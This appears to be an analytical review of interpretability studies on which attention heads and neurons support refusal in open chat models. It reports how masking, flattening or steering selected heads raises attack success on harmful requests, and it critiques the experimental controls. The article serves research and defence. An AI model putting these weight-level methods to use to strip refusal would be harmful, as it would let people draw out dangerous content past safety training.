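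Some evidence also suggests that the ablation affects refusal specifically. Afterwards, Llama-2's scores on five tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge fell only slightly, so the model hadn't stopped refusing simply because it could no longer read the question. Its scores were also usually higher than those of versions compressed with two standard pruning methods.

Disabling three heads gave an attack success rate of 0.72, close to the 0.73 of ActSVD, an earlier method that altered about 5% of the model's parameters. The three heads account for 0.018% by the researchers' count, which is a much finer localisation. However, the share of parameters is a poor measure of an intervention's size. A head's few parameters determine where it attends at every position in the text, and the ablation overrides that attention pattern throughout.

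The result also depends on the prompt format. The main experiments used a plain query-and-answer layout. With Llama-2's official chat markup and a one-line system prompt, the intact model complied with none of the harmful requests, and the ablation raised its compliance rate to just over 0.3. This is a large effect, but about half the size of the one the paper is known for. In some examples with a longer system prompt about safety, the ablated model copied out part of the prompt instead of refusing or answering.

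The head seems to affect more than the opening words of an answer. Chat models sometimes start to comply and then refuse. When Zhou and colleagues forced Llama-2 to begin with an agreeable phrase, the intact model complied with 35% to 47% of the requests, depending on the dataset. With the head disabled, it complied with 68% to 76%. If the head only helped the model choose "Sorry" as its first word, disabling it should have made little difference once the researchers had fixed the opening.

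### Attention parameters from before alignment

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b share a base model, and their top-ranked heads overlap. This suggests that these heads acquired their role during pre-training, when the model learned to predict text, rather than during the later training that taught it to refuse.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing an aligned model's attention parameters with those of the base model and leaving everything else unchanged. The resulting model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the aligned model. Undoing alignment training's changes to the attention heads therefore affected refusal far less than disabling one head did.

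These two findings are compatible, because a head can be necessary for refusal even if alignment training barely changed it. Suppose a head in the base model already picks out the words that make a request dangerous, because that information is useful for predicting text. Alignment training could then leave the head almost unchanged and teach later feed-forward layers to turn its output into a refusal. Restoring the base model's version of the head would preserve refusal, since it supplies the same information. Forcing the head to average over the whole text would remove that information, so the feed-forward layers would lack the input they need to produce a refusal.

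The swap shows more definitely where the training acted. The hybrid differs from the base model only in its parameters outside attention, most of which are in the feed-forward layers. Changes to those parameters must therefore be enough to produce refusal when the base model's heads supply the input. But the changes to the attention heads might also be enough by themselves, as in the OR arrangement. The reverse hybrid, with aligned attention and base parameters everywhere else, would settle this. If it refused, alignment training would have built two routes to refusal. If it complied, refusal would depend on the changes outside attention.

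### Fifty heads in four models

Huang and colleagues used true masking, on far more heads. They ranked heads by how much each wrote along the refusal direction, set the top ones to zero, and used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers as harmful or not. With no system prompt, masking about 50 heads sharply raised the share of harmful answers in all four of their models. That is about 5% of the heads in three of the models and 6% in Qwen2, which has 784. Their published examples include a compliant answer from Qwen with only 20 heads masked, and from Llama-2 and Qwen2 with 40 masked.

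The main reason to take this result seriously is that these answers were coherent. A classifier that looks for harmful content should also be less likely than a list of refusal phrases to count broken text as compliance. With around 200 heads masked, the answers did become very short or incoherent, and the researchers stopped there.

Qwen behaved differently before it reached that point, and began to reply that it was sorry but wasn't sure what the user meant. Of its answers to 50 prompts, none took this form with 50 heads masked, but 2 (4%) did with 100, 18 (36%) with 150 and 23 (46%) with 200. A phrase-based judge would count these replies as refusals because of the apology, and a harmfulness classifier would count them as safe, so under either measure refusal would seem to recover as more heads were masked. Huang and colleagues interpret the replies as growing confusion, which is more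 plausible than a recovery because the requests were clear.

They don't report masking random heads as a control, which is the main weakness of the experiment. Fifty heads is a substantial part of a model, so without that control it isn't clear how much refusal would survive the loss of any 50. General damage could make a model stop refusing before it loses its fluency, which might explain the coherent harmful answers. The researchers report that the same masking had a much more gradual effect after they retrained the models to spread refusal across more heads. However, the retraining switched off random heads, so it may also have made the models better at coping with any missing heads.

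The result is also less general than it looks, because the researchers ranked the heads again for every prompt. They showed that each request has some set of about 50 heads whose removal tends to stop refusal, but not that one fixed set works for all requests. In Llama-2 the difference may be small, since the top 50 heads were similar from prompt to prompt. Masking a fixed set on new prompts would test this directly.

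### Twenty heads and almost no change

Srivastava and Panda found nearly the opposite. They ranked heads by the attention each gives to the system prompt, then masked the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 and tested each model on 50 HarmBench requests, counting how many refusals turned into compliance. Before masking, Mistral-7B refused 39 of the requests, Llama-3-8B refused 49 and Gemma-2-9B refused all 50.

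One did in Mistral, one in Llama-3 and none in Gemma. The counts were the same for every number of masked heads from 5 to 20. Masking 20 random heads from outside the selected group changed no refusals in any model.

With so few prompts, it is worth working out how large an effect the test could have missed. The usual tool is an exact 95% confidence interval. Its upper end is the true rate p at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For Gemma, with no changes in 50 refusals, this gives

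(1 − p)^50 = 0.025, so p ≈ 7.1%

For Mistral, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one change as well as the chance of none:

(1 − p)^39 + 39p(1 − p)^38 = 0.025, so p ≈ 13.5%

The same formula gives a bound of about 10.9% for Llama-3, where one of 49 refusals changed. These bounds assume that the prompts are a random sample of harmful requests. They are not, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

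The test is therefore large enough to rule out an effect like the one in Llama-2. If masking had reversed 60% of Llama-3's refusals, the chance of seeing at most one reversal in 49 would be effectively zero. But the test can't rule out a small effect. If the true rate were 5%, there would still be as few reversals as observed, or fewer, about 41% of the time for Mistral, 29% for Llama-3 and 8% for Gemma. For the same reason, the difference between one reversal with the selected heads and none with the random heads is uninformative.

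Keyword matching is less of a problem here than usual. Its most common error is counting nonsense and evasions as compliance, which would have inflated the number of reversals. It could have hidden an effect only if the masked models had complied in answers that still contained a refusal phrase.

A random-head control is most useful when masking the selected heads has an effect, because it shows that the effect is specific to them. A null result needs a different control, which is another set of heads in the same model whose masking stops refusal on the same prompts. This would show that the set-up can detect such a set when there is one. Until someone finds one, the result shows only that these models do not need these particular heads to refuse.

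Srivastava and Panda argue that the heads do carry a safety signal and that the rest of the network compensates for its loss. Such self-repair is plausible, but a null result would also be expected if the heads had nothing to do with refusal. This second explanation is a serious possibility because they selected heads that attend to the system prompt. If a model refuses just as often without a system prompt, masking those heads should change nothing. Running the three models without one would be an easy check. A continuous measure, such as the difference between the "Sorry" and "Sure" logits, would help test for self-repair because it could shrink even if every answer remained a refusal.

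### Removing heads and neurons together

*SafeSeek* suggests that part of the refusal mechanism lies outside the attention heads, which would be another reason why masking heads might have little effect. Yu and colleagues trained switches on 100 requests from LLM-LAT, then removed the parts of the model that the switches had selected. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 31 heads and 0.79% of the feed-forward neurons raised the attack success rate on LLM-LAT requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, which was not used in training, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The corresponding removal in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 0.3% to 99.2% on LLM-LAT and from 6.3% to 94.2% on AgentHarm.

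They repeated the search in Llama with different kinds of parts available.

| Parts removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, LLM-LAT | Attack success, AgentHarm | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 heads and 0.79% of feed-forward neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | −5.5 points |
| 91 heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | −10.4 points |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.5 points |

MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. Removing 91 heads damaged the model's general knowledge nearly twice as much as the combined removal did, and about 40% of harmful requests still got no harmful answer. If attention heads alone were responsible for refusal in this model, a search free to choose any of them should have found a smaller set with a larger effect.

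In the search behind the last row, Yu and colleagues count single units inside the attention modules as "neurons", so the result does not prove that refusal sits in the feed-forward layers. Searching over small units found a more effective set than searching over whole heads, perhaps because a head does several jobs and only some of its units contribute to refusal. That would also explain why removing whole heads lowered MMLU scores so much.

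The main comparison is with the intact model. For the heads-only result, a comparison with a model that had 91 random heads masked would be more informative, since the ten-point drop on MMLU suggests wider damage. The combined result is less open to this objection because general performance held up better and Llama Guard had to classify the answers as harmful.

Together with the attention swap, these results make it likely that refusal depends on heads and feed-forward layers working together. The swap suggests that the feed-forward layers hold most of what alignment training added in the Llama-2 family, and *SafeSeek* found that removing heads alone is not the most effective way to stop refusal in Llama-3.1. The agreement between these two findings is encouraging, but they come from different models and methods, so they aren't directly comparable.

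### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

The experiments so far looked for heads whose removal weakens refusal, but removing some heads strengthens it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Many of these models comply with harmful requests more often than ordinary chat models do, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models fail to recognise harm or recognise it and answer anyway.

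They began with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. If h_j is the activation vector at token j, the probe's refusal score is

score_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h_j + b)))

where w and b are numbers learned from examples of refusals and ordinary answers. The probe identified refusals with more than 95% accuracy on validation examples. The researchers then computed the score at every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

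In the poorly aligned models, such as small Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which are fixed markup between the reasoning and the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. The better-aligned Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and made the models refuse more often.

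The closing markup is the same for every request, but the drop occurred only for harmful ones. The cause must therefore lie in something that the final tokens pick up from earlier in the text, and only attention heads can move that information. To find the heads responsible, the researchers took what each head h writes to the residual stream at the cliff and gave it to the probe alone:

s_h = w · (output of head h) + b

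This resembles RDSHA but keeps the sign, so it separates heads that push towards refusal from those that push away from it. Like RDSHA, it may be inaccurate for early heads if later layers transform their output, because the researchers trained the probe on the last layer.

A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues scaled down the output of about 3% of the heads, which reduced the attack success rate of poorly aligned models to below 10%. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31, the same number that *SafeSeek* removed from Llama-3.1, along with some neurons, to stop it refusing. Suppressing similar numbers of heads can thus increase or decrease refusal, depending on which heads are chosen.

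The evidence that these heads suppress refusal is fairly good, because the intervention both raised the probe's refusal score and lowered the rate of harmful answers. The lower rate alone is less convincing, because the researchers counted every answer that the judge, Llama Guard 4, did not label harmful as a refusal, which would include confused or empty answers. They reduced this risk by rescaling the activations after each intervention to keep the model from breaking down. Showing that the heads specifically suppress *appropriate* refusals would also require checking that the altered model still answers harmless questions.

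Ships and RDSHA don't account for the sign of a head's contribution, so they could select heads with opposite effects on refusal. The effects of masking these heads together would partly cancel out, so a small overall change in refusal can hide two larger, opposing changes.

The chat models in these experiments are all dense, meaning every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight systems, have several such networks per layer and send each token through only a few of them. If feed-forward layers play a large part in turning a harm signal into a refusal, the effect of masking a head could depend on which networks process the request. The results from dense models are therefore weak evidence about what masking would do in mixture-of-experts models.

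### How much do the number of heads and the selection rule explain?

The results conflict most clearly on Llama-3-8B. Huang et al. and Srivastava and Panda both masked heads in this model. One team saw refusal collapse, while the other saw one of 49 answers change. One team masked about 50 heads and the other at most 20.

That difference could be enough. In the earlier example of ten heads that each add one unit, masking four changes nothing and masking a fifth stops refusal. A real model with a similar threshold might still refuse with 20 heads masked but not with 50. The flat results between 5 and 20 heads are consistent with this, since masking would have no visible effect until the model reached the threshold. But Qwen gave a compliant answer after 20 heads were masked, so masking 20 well-chosen heads is enough for at least one request in at least one model.

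The selection rule is probably the more important factor. RDSHA selects heads by what they write along the refusal direction, while Srivastava and Panda's score selects them by where they attend and may include some that only attend to a sink. There is no strong reason to expect the two groups to behave alike, even if they were the same size.

The published results can't separate the effect of the number of heads masked from the effect of the rule for choosing them, because the studies also used different requests and judges, and only one included a system prompt. A single experiment could separate them by masking 10, 20, 50 and 100 heads in Llama-3-8B, chosen by each rule and at random, with the same requests and judge throughout. If refusal collapsed at 50 heads under every rule, including random choice, the number of heads would be what matters, whereas a collapse only under RDSHA would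 mean that the rule matters.

Disabling one head in Llama-2 had a far larger effect than masking 20 had in any of Srivastava and Panda's models, so the number of heads can't explain the Llama-2 result. The choice of head and the way of disabling it could both contribute. When Zhou and colleagues kept their dataset-level formula but used masking instead of uniform attention, the attack success rate barely changed. However, each method produces its own ranking of heads, with little overlap in the top ten, so the two tests probably disabled different heads in different ways.

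## Why does the way a head is disabled change the result?

Llama-2-7b-chat stopped refusing most harmful requests when Zhou and colleagues flattened one head's attention, but refusal hardly changed when they shrank the output of top-ranked heads almost to zero. This is puzzling because a head with almost no output passes on almost no information, while a head with flattened attention still passes on some. What each operation leaves in the residual stream partly explains the difference.

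### What a disabled head still writes

A head's output on a prompt x is its average output over many prompts, μ, plus its deviation from that average on x, δ(x).

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Only the variation, δ(x), can carry information about the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare two common ways of disabling a head. Masking, or zero ablation, removes both μ and δ(x), while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and so removes only δ(x).

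The choice between zeroing a head and mean ablation matters most when the head always adds the same thing. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds a constant 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers rely on the 100, so zeroing the head can do serious damage even though it carries no information. Mean ablation avoids this damage because it replaces the head's output with its average, which is still 100.

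Resampling ablation replaces a head's output with one the same head produced on another prompt. The replacement may not fit the rest of the text, but it is always an output the head has produced, which an average of many outputs may not be. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also defines counterfactual versions, which take the replacement from a chosen set of contrasting prompts. For refusal, the obvious contrast would be harmless requests.

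| Operation | What the head writes afterwards |
|---|---|
| Masking (zero ablation) | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The same average vector for every prompt |
| Resampling ablation | Its output on some other prompt |
| Uniform-attention ablation | An evenly weighted average over all the tokens so far |
| Subtracting a refusal component | Its normal output, shifted away from the refusal direction |

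Zhou and colleagues carry out both of their operations by multiplying one of the head's matrices by a tiny number ε. If they shrink the matrix that determines what the head extracts from each token, ε passes straight through the sum:

Σ_j A_ij (ε W_OV) x_j = ε Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

Multiplying a head's value matrix by a small factor ε shrinks its whole output by the same factor, which amounts to masking the head. Multiplying the query or key matrix by ε instead scales the matching scores s_ij inside the softmax. Every exp(ε s_ij) is then close to 1, so token i gives a weight of about 1/i to itself and each token before it. At the hundredth token, a word that used to receive 80% of the head's attention gets about 1%, the same as every other token.

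Flattening and masking also differ in their effect on the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and flattening doesn't change the head's output there. Masking erases that output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* doesn't ablate the first position, even when zeroing a component. The paper explains that heads may attend to this token by default when nothing else in the text stands out, and that the token is the same for every input.

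Even masking can remove the wrong thing if the code applies it at the wrong point. Inside an attention layer, the heads' outputs sit side by side in one long vector until a final matrix mixes them. A program that zeroes one head's slots after the mixing removes a slice of every head's contribution instead of the whole of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing before and after the mixing on a copying task. The effects of the two methods, head by head, were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Zhou and colleagues avoid this error because they shrink the head's own matrices, before the mixing.

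Researchers disagree about whether to use zero ablation or mean ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes zero ablation as a clear test of necessity, but notes that mean ablation is less likely to create activations that never occur in normal use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive. Cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task meant keeping more parts when the rest were zeroed than when they were mean-ablated. By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* found that the practical forms of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It used zeroing, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

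Sometimes the choice of method makes little difference. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that map an item in a series to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday. One of its main measurements gave much the same result with resampling as with mean ablation.

### Uniform attention against masking in Llama-2

For refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, the way heads are disabled seems to make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues used their dataset-level score to choose groups of one to five heads, then averaged the change in attack success rate over the five group sizes. The rate rose by 0.68 on Malicious Instruct and 0.63 on JailbreakBench with uniform attention, but by only 0.02 and 0.00 with output shrinking.

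Each way of disabling heads has its own ranking, and the top tens have few heads in common, so the comparison changes both which heads are disabled and how. Under masking, the search may simply have picked heads that have little to do with refusal.

Their other set of results supports this suspicion. When they chose heads separately for each request, using the change in next-token probabilities, masking worked much better:

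| Heads disabled per request | Uniform attention: Malicious Instruct / JailbreakBench | Masking: Malicious Instruct / JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.66 / +0.62 | +0.07 / +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.33 / +0.39 | +0.32 / +0.41 |
| 5 | +0.56 / +0.52 | +0.28 / +0.44 |

There is no gap between masking and uniform attention when three heads are disabled. With one head, the gap is almost as wide as before, so the choice of heads is unlikely to fully explain it. Masking seems to take several heads to do what uniform attention can do with one.

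The results for Vicuna-7b are less consistent. With dataset-level heads, uniform attention raised attack success by 0.33 on JailbreakBench, compared with 0.08 for masking. On Malicious Instruct, masking raised it slightly more, by 0.13 compared with 0.11. Testing only Vicuna on Malicious Instruct would therefore have suggested that the method of disabling a head doesn't matter.

Forcing Llama-2 to begin with an agreeable phrase produced results consistent with the main comparison. Shrinking a head's output raised compliance by only 4 or 5 percentage points, while making its attention uniform raised it by 29 to 40.

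### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a model could still refuse when a head is masked but not when the head's attention is made uniform. Suppose the head can attend to five tokens: a harmful word, an attention sink and three filler words. Full attention to the harmful word would add 2 to the refusal signal, full attention to the sink would add 0, and full attention to any one filler word would subtract 1. Normally the head gives 0.8 of its attention to the harmful word and 0.2 to the sink. The other heads add 1.0, and the model refuses if the total is at least 0.9.

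| Change to the head | What the head writes | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = +1.6 | 2.6 | Refuses |
| Masking | 0 | 1.0 | Refuses |
| Uniform attention | (2 + 0 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 5 = −0.2 | 0.8 | Complies |
| Attention moved from the harmful word to filler | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8 | 0.2 | Complies |

The intact model's total is 1.7 above the threshold for refusal. Masking the head lowers the total by 1.6, which leaves it just above the threshold. Uniform attention lowers it by 1.8 and moving the attention to filler lowers it by 2.4, so both take it below the threshold. These reductions are larger because the head's contribution to refusal becomes negative. Masking a second head like this one would also take the total below the threshold, which is consistent with the Llama-2 results for groups of heads.

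The outcome depends on the numbers chosen. If the filler words were worth 0, the head would write +0.4 under uniform attention, and the model would refuse by a wider margin than under masking. If the other heads supplied only 0.8, masking would stop refusal too. The number of filler words also matters. With 18 instead of three, uniform attention gives (2 − 18) / 20 = −0.8, as low as moving the attention to filler.

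The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts supply the mean, so two researchers could both report "mean ablation" of the same head and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the head writes −0.4 on harmless requests and averages +0.6 over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If the mean comes from the mixed set, the total is 1.6 and the model refuses. If it comes from harmless requests alone, the total is 0.6 and the model complies.

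The example assumes that some tokens reduce the refusal signal. Yin and colleagues found such tokens in the heads they call compromised, where the wording of successful jailbreaks pushed the signal well below its level on harmless requests. It is unknown whether ordinary filler words do the same in the Llama-2 head. A researcher could check by projecting what the head extracts from each token onto the refusal direction.

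### Pushing a head against refusal

Yin and colleagues made heads write against refusal deliberately. At the last token of the user's instruction, they changed each selected head's output to

new output = output − α r_h

where r_h is the refusal direction traced back to head h, and α is a constant that stays the same for every request. The intact models complied with almost none of the harmful requests. With eight compromised heads altered, attack success reached 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Altering all the compromised heads, about 20 in each model, brought it to 99.5% and 83.7%. The same intervention on equally large sets of random heads gave final rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%, averaged over ten runs.

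At first sight, this looks like proof that the models need these heads' signal in order to refuse. Yin and colleagues do call the experiment an ablation, but their formula does something else. To remove a head's refusal component, they would have to subtract exactly what the head had written along r_h:

new output = output − (output · r_h / ‖r_h‖²) r_h

Removing a head's entire component along r_h would mean subtracting a different amount for each request, and would always leave that component at zero. Subtracting a fixed amount can overshoot, because if the head has written less refusal signal than the researchers subtract, its output ends up pointing away from refusal.

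In the invented example, exact removal takes the head from +1.6 to 0, which has the same effect as masking, and the model still refuses. To make the model comply, a researcher would have to subtract more than 1.7, which is more than the head wrote. The experiment therefore shows that pushing against refusal at eight heads is enough to stop it, but not that the model would stop refusing if those heads simply contributed nothing.

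Attack success rose along an S-shaped curve as more heads were altered, slowly at first and then steeply. This shape would arise if refusal depended on whether the heads' combined contribution passed a threshold, since the first few alterations would move the total closer to the threshold without crossing it.

The random-head control makes it unlikely that disturbing any 20 heads would produce the same result, but it isn't perfectly matched. More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, where a disturbance can spread through most of the network. The researchers don't mention matching the random heads by layer, and without matching, those heads would usually be in later layers. They also don't describe rescaling r_h for each head, so the same α may disturb some heads more than others. They report no test of a random direction in the compromised heads, which would show whether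 the effect depends on the direction or whether any disturbance of those heads would cause it.

Most of the answers the researchers publish are fluent, which is evidence against general damage, but a few are odd. With four heads altered, Llama-2 repeated one refusal sentence word for word, and Llama-3 answered another request by explaining how to use a safeguard that the user had asked how to evade. The researchers leave a full test of the altered models' other abilities to future work.

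Srivastava and Panda found that redirecting attention in safety-heavy layers broke refusal in two of the three models where masking had not. Their explanation is similar to the one in the invented example: the rest of the network can compensate for a masked head's missing output, but a redirected head keeps producing the wrong output. However, the redirection acted on whole layers and the masking on at most 20 heads, so part of the difference may come from the size of the intervention.

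### Self-repair

Work on other tasks supports the idea that the rest of the network compensates for a disabled component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes once every later layer has processed the replaced output.

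For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. At middle depths, where later parts of the model compensated most, they restored about 70% of the loss. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers that pushed the top answer down less than they normally do. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a part is unimportant.

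They had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models, using the measure

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, self-repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another.

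Some of it required no backup heads at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and whatever remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, disabling the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly two-fifths of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most. The scale shifted in this direction on 91% of those tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to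 hold the scale fixed.

This final rescaling can't explain why a masked model still refuses, though. In models like Llama, it multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change whether "Sorry" ranks above "Sure". It can only make the effect of masking look smaller. For the model to keep refusing, later heads or feed-forward layers would have to compensate for the masking.

Refusal may also survive masking without self-repair. In the invented example, the other heads supply +1.0 both before and after masking. It would be self-repair if they supplied +0.5 before masking and +1.0 after. The number of refusals would be the same in both cases, so counting them can't show whether self-repair occurred. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Rushing and Nanda tested refusal.

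Self-repair has a bigger problem explaining the Llama-2 results. It can account for the weak effect of masking a head, but not by itself for the stronger effect of flattening the head's attention. Flattening also removes most of the head's harm signal, so later heads that respond when the signal is missing should respond in both cases. Explaining the difference takes an additional assumption, such as that the flattened head's output pushes the model away from refusing, which leaves later heads more to repair.

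Another possible explanation comes from Rushing and Nanda, who speculate that some heads write a signal that a task is complete, and that later heads take over only when this signal is absent. If a flattened head still wrote something like this signal, the later heads might not take over. In support of their idea, they found heads whose contribution shrinks when they receive a copy of their own output as input. They also cite evidence against it, including common types of head that don't seem to undergo self-repair.

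### Lost information or unnatural activations?

Zhou and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that safety heads extract the crucial information from a request and can't pick out what is malicious when their attention is spread evenly. This is a reasonable account of why uniform attention breaks refusal, but it doesn't explain why masking fails to, because a masked head extracts nothing either. They suggest that a head's influence can persist after its removal because models contain redundant parameters. But if other parts of the model hold the same information, they should also preserve refusal under uniform attention.

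Lost information therefore can't fully explain why the two operations give different results on a single head. Either the flattened head writes something that harms refusal, as in the worked example, or the model reacts differently to the two changes. At the dataset level, the two operations probably acted on different heads, so there may be less of a difference to explain.

The flattened head's output could be misleading in a specific way, or simply unusual. Rushing and Nanda point out that any ablation, which includes uniform attention as well as masking, can put a model into a state that no input would produce, where it may behave erratically. If a head normally gives nearly all its attention to a sink and writes almost nothing, masking it changes very little. Flattening its attention makes it add an average of the whole prompt to the stream, perhaps for the first time. If this disrupted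 refusal, the head would look critical even though it had played no part before.

Two findings are evidence against general disruption as the explanation in Llama-2. First, making attention uniform in most of the other heads, one at a time, had almost no effect on refusal. Second, uniform attention affected refusal more than output shrinking did, yet it seems to have done less damage to the model's other abilities. With uniform attention, Llama-2's scores on general tests usually stayed above those of pruned versions of the model, while output shrinking left them closer to the pruned versions' scores. These results are hard to explain if the model had merely broken down, but they don't rule out that uniform attention creates a strange signal that happens to disturb refusal in particular.

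On current evidence, the single-head gap seems most likely to come from a misleading signal combined with redundancy elsewhere. This would explain why flattening one head has a strong effect, while masking one has a weak effect and masking three has a much stronger one. It is still an inference, because nobody has measured what the flattened head writes.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

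The most useful test, and one of the easiest, would be for Zhou and colleagues to apply both operations to the heads that each search selected. If masking the heads from the uniform-attention search stopped refusal, the choice of heads would explain most of the gap. If it didn't, the operation itself would matter.

Random changes of equal size would test for unnatural activations. The researcher measures how far an operation moves a head's output,

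d = ‖new output − normal output‖

and then adds a random vector of length d to the normal output instead. If refusal survives many such vectors but not uniform attention, the size of the disturbance can't be the cause. A variant suited to attention would shuffle the head's weights among the tokens. The head would still concentrate on a few words, but on the wrong ones.

Resampling, which replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt, could isolate the information about harm. One run would use the output from a different harmful request, and another would use the output from a harmless request of the same form. Both replacements are vectors that the head actually produces. If the model still refuses with the replacement from the harmful request but not with the one from the harmless request, it depends on the head's information about harm. If it stops refusing with both, the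 more likely cause is a mismatch between the replacement and the rest of the prompt.

To detect self-repair, a researcher could mask a head twice, once with all later parts free to react and once with their outputs frozen at their normal values. If the "Sorry" minus "Sure" difference fell more in the frozen run, that would show that later parts had been compensating. This works best for late heads, since McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect on the logits despite large total effects. The top head in Llama-2 is in layer 2, so it would be better to follow the refusal signal at a middle layer and see whether other heads start to contribute more when that head is masked.

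All these tests need a sensitive measure and fresh prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a procedure worth following. It chooses heads on one half of the data, tests them on the other half, and compares the effect with 1,000 random draws of matched controls. On the copying task, the top five heads passed with p = 0.001, about the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. The procedure also scores log-probabilities, which can show a loss of confidence even when the predicted token stays the same.

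## What is an attention sink, and why do models form one?

The worked example above included an attention sink, a token that the head could attend to without adding to the refusal signal. Real models have such tokens, and many heads give one of them more attention than all the other tokens combined. The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention, so a head that responds to dangerous words must still attend to something when the text contains none.

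Suppose a head reads four ordinary words, each with a matching score of 0, and full attention to any one of them would add 1 to the residual stream in some direction. Each word gets a quarter of the attention, so the head adds 1 even though nothing in the text is relevant to it. Now put a sink in front of the words, with a score of 5 and a contribution of only 0.02. Since exp(5) is about 148, the sink's weight is 148/152, or 0.974, and each word gets about 0.0066. The head now writes

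0.974 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.0066 × 1 ≈ 0.046

which is less than 5% of what it wrote before. If a relevant word with a score of 8 replaces one of the four, that word gets 95% of the attention and the head writes about 0.95. The sink therefore works like a threshold, since only words that score well above 5 get much attention. It needs both a high score and a value vector close to zero, the value vector being what the head extracts from a token.

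### From long chats to very large activations

The name comes from research on long conversations. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent results. Performance collapsed as soon as they discarded those for the first few tokens. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept results for the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept them for the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

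Removing a sink takes away most of the total that softmax divides by. In the example above, each word's weight would rise from 0.0066 back to 0.25, and the head would again produce a full-strength output even though no word is relevant. Xiao and colleagues argue that models use the first tokens as sinks because every later token can attend to them.

Researchers knew of similar patterns before the term "attention sink" was in use. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes heads in the older language model BERT that gave over half their attention to separators and punctuation.

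*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) linked sinks to a few extremely large values in the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was about 10,000 times the median. At most four such values appeared among some 40,000 in a short text, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in an early layer and stayed nearly constant until close to the end of the network. After they appeared, attention concentrated on the tokens that carried them.

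Setting those four numbers to zero in one layer destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.9%. The four numbers are a real counterpart to the head that always adds 100.

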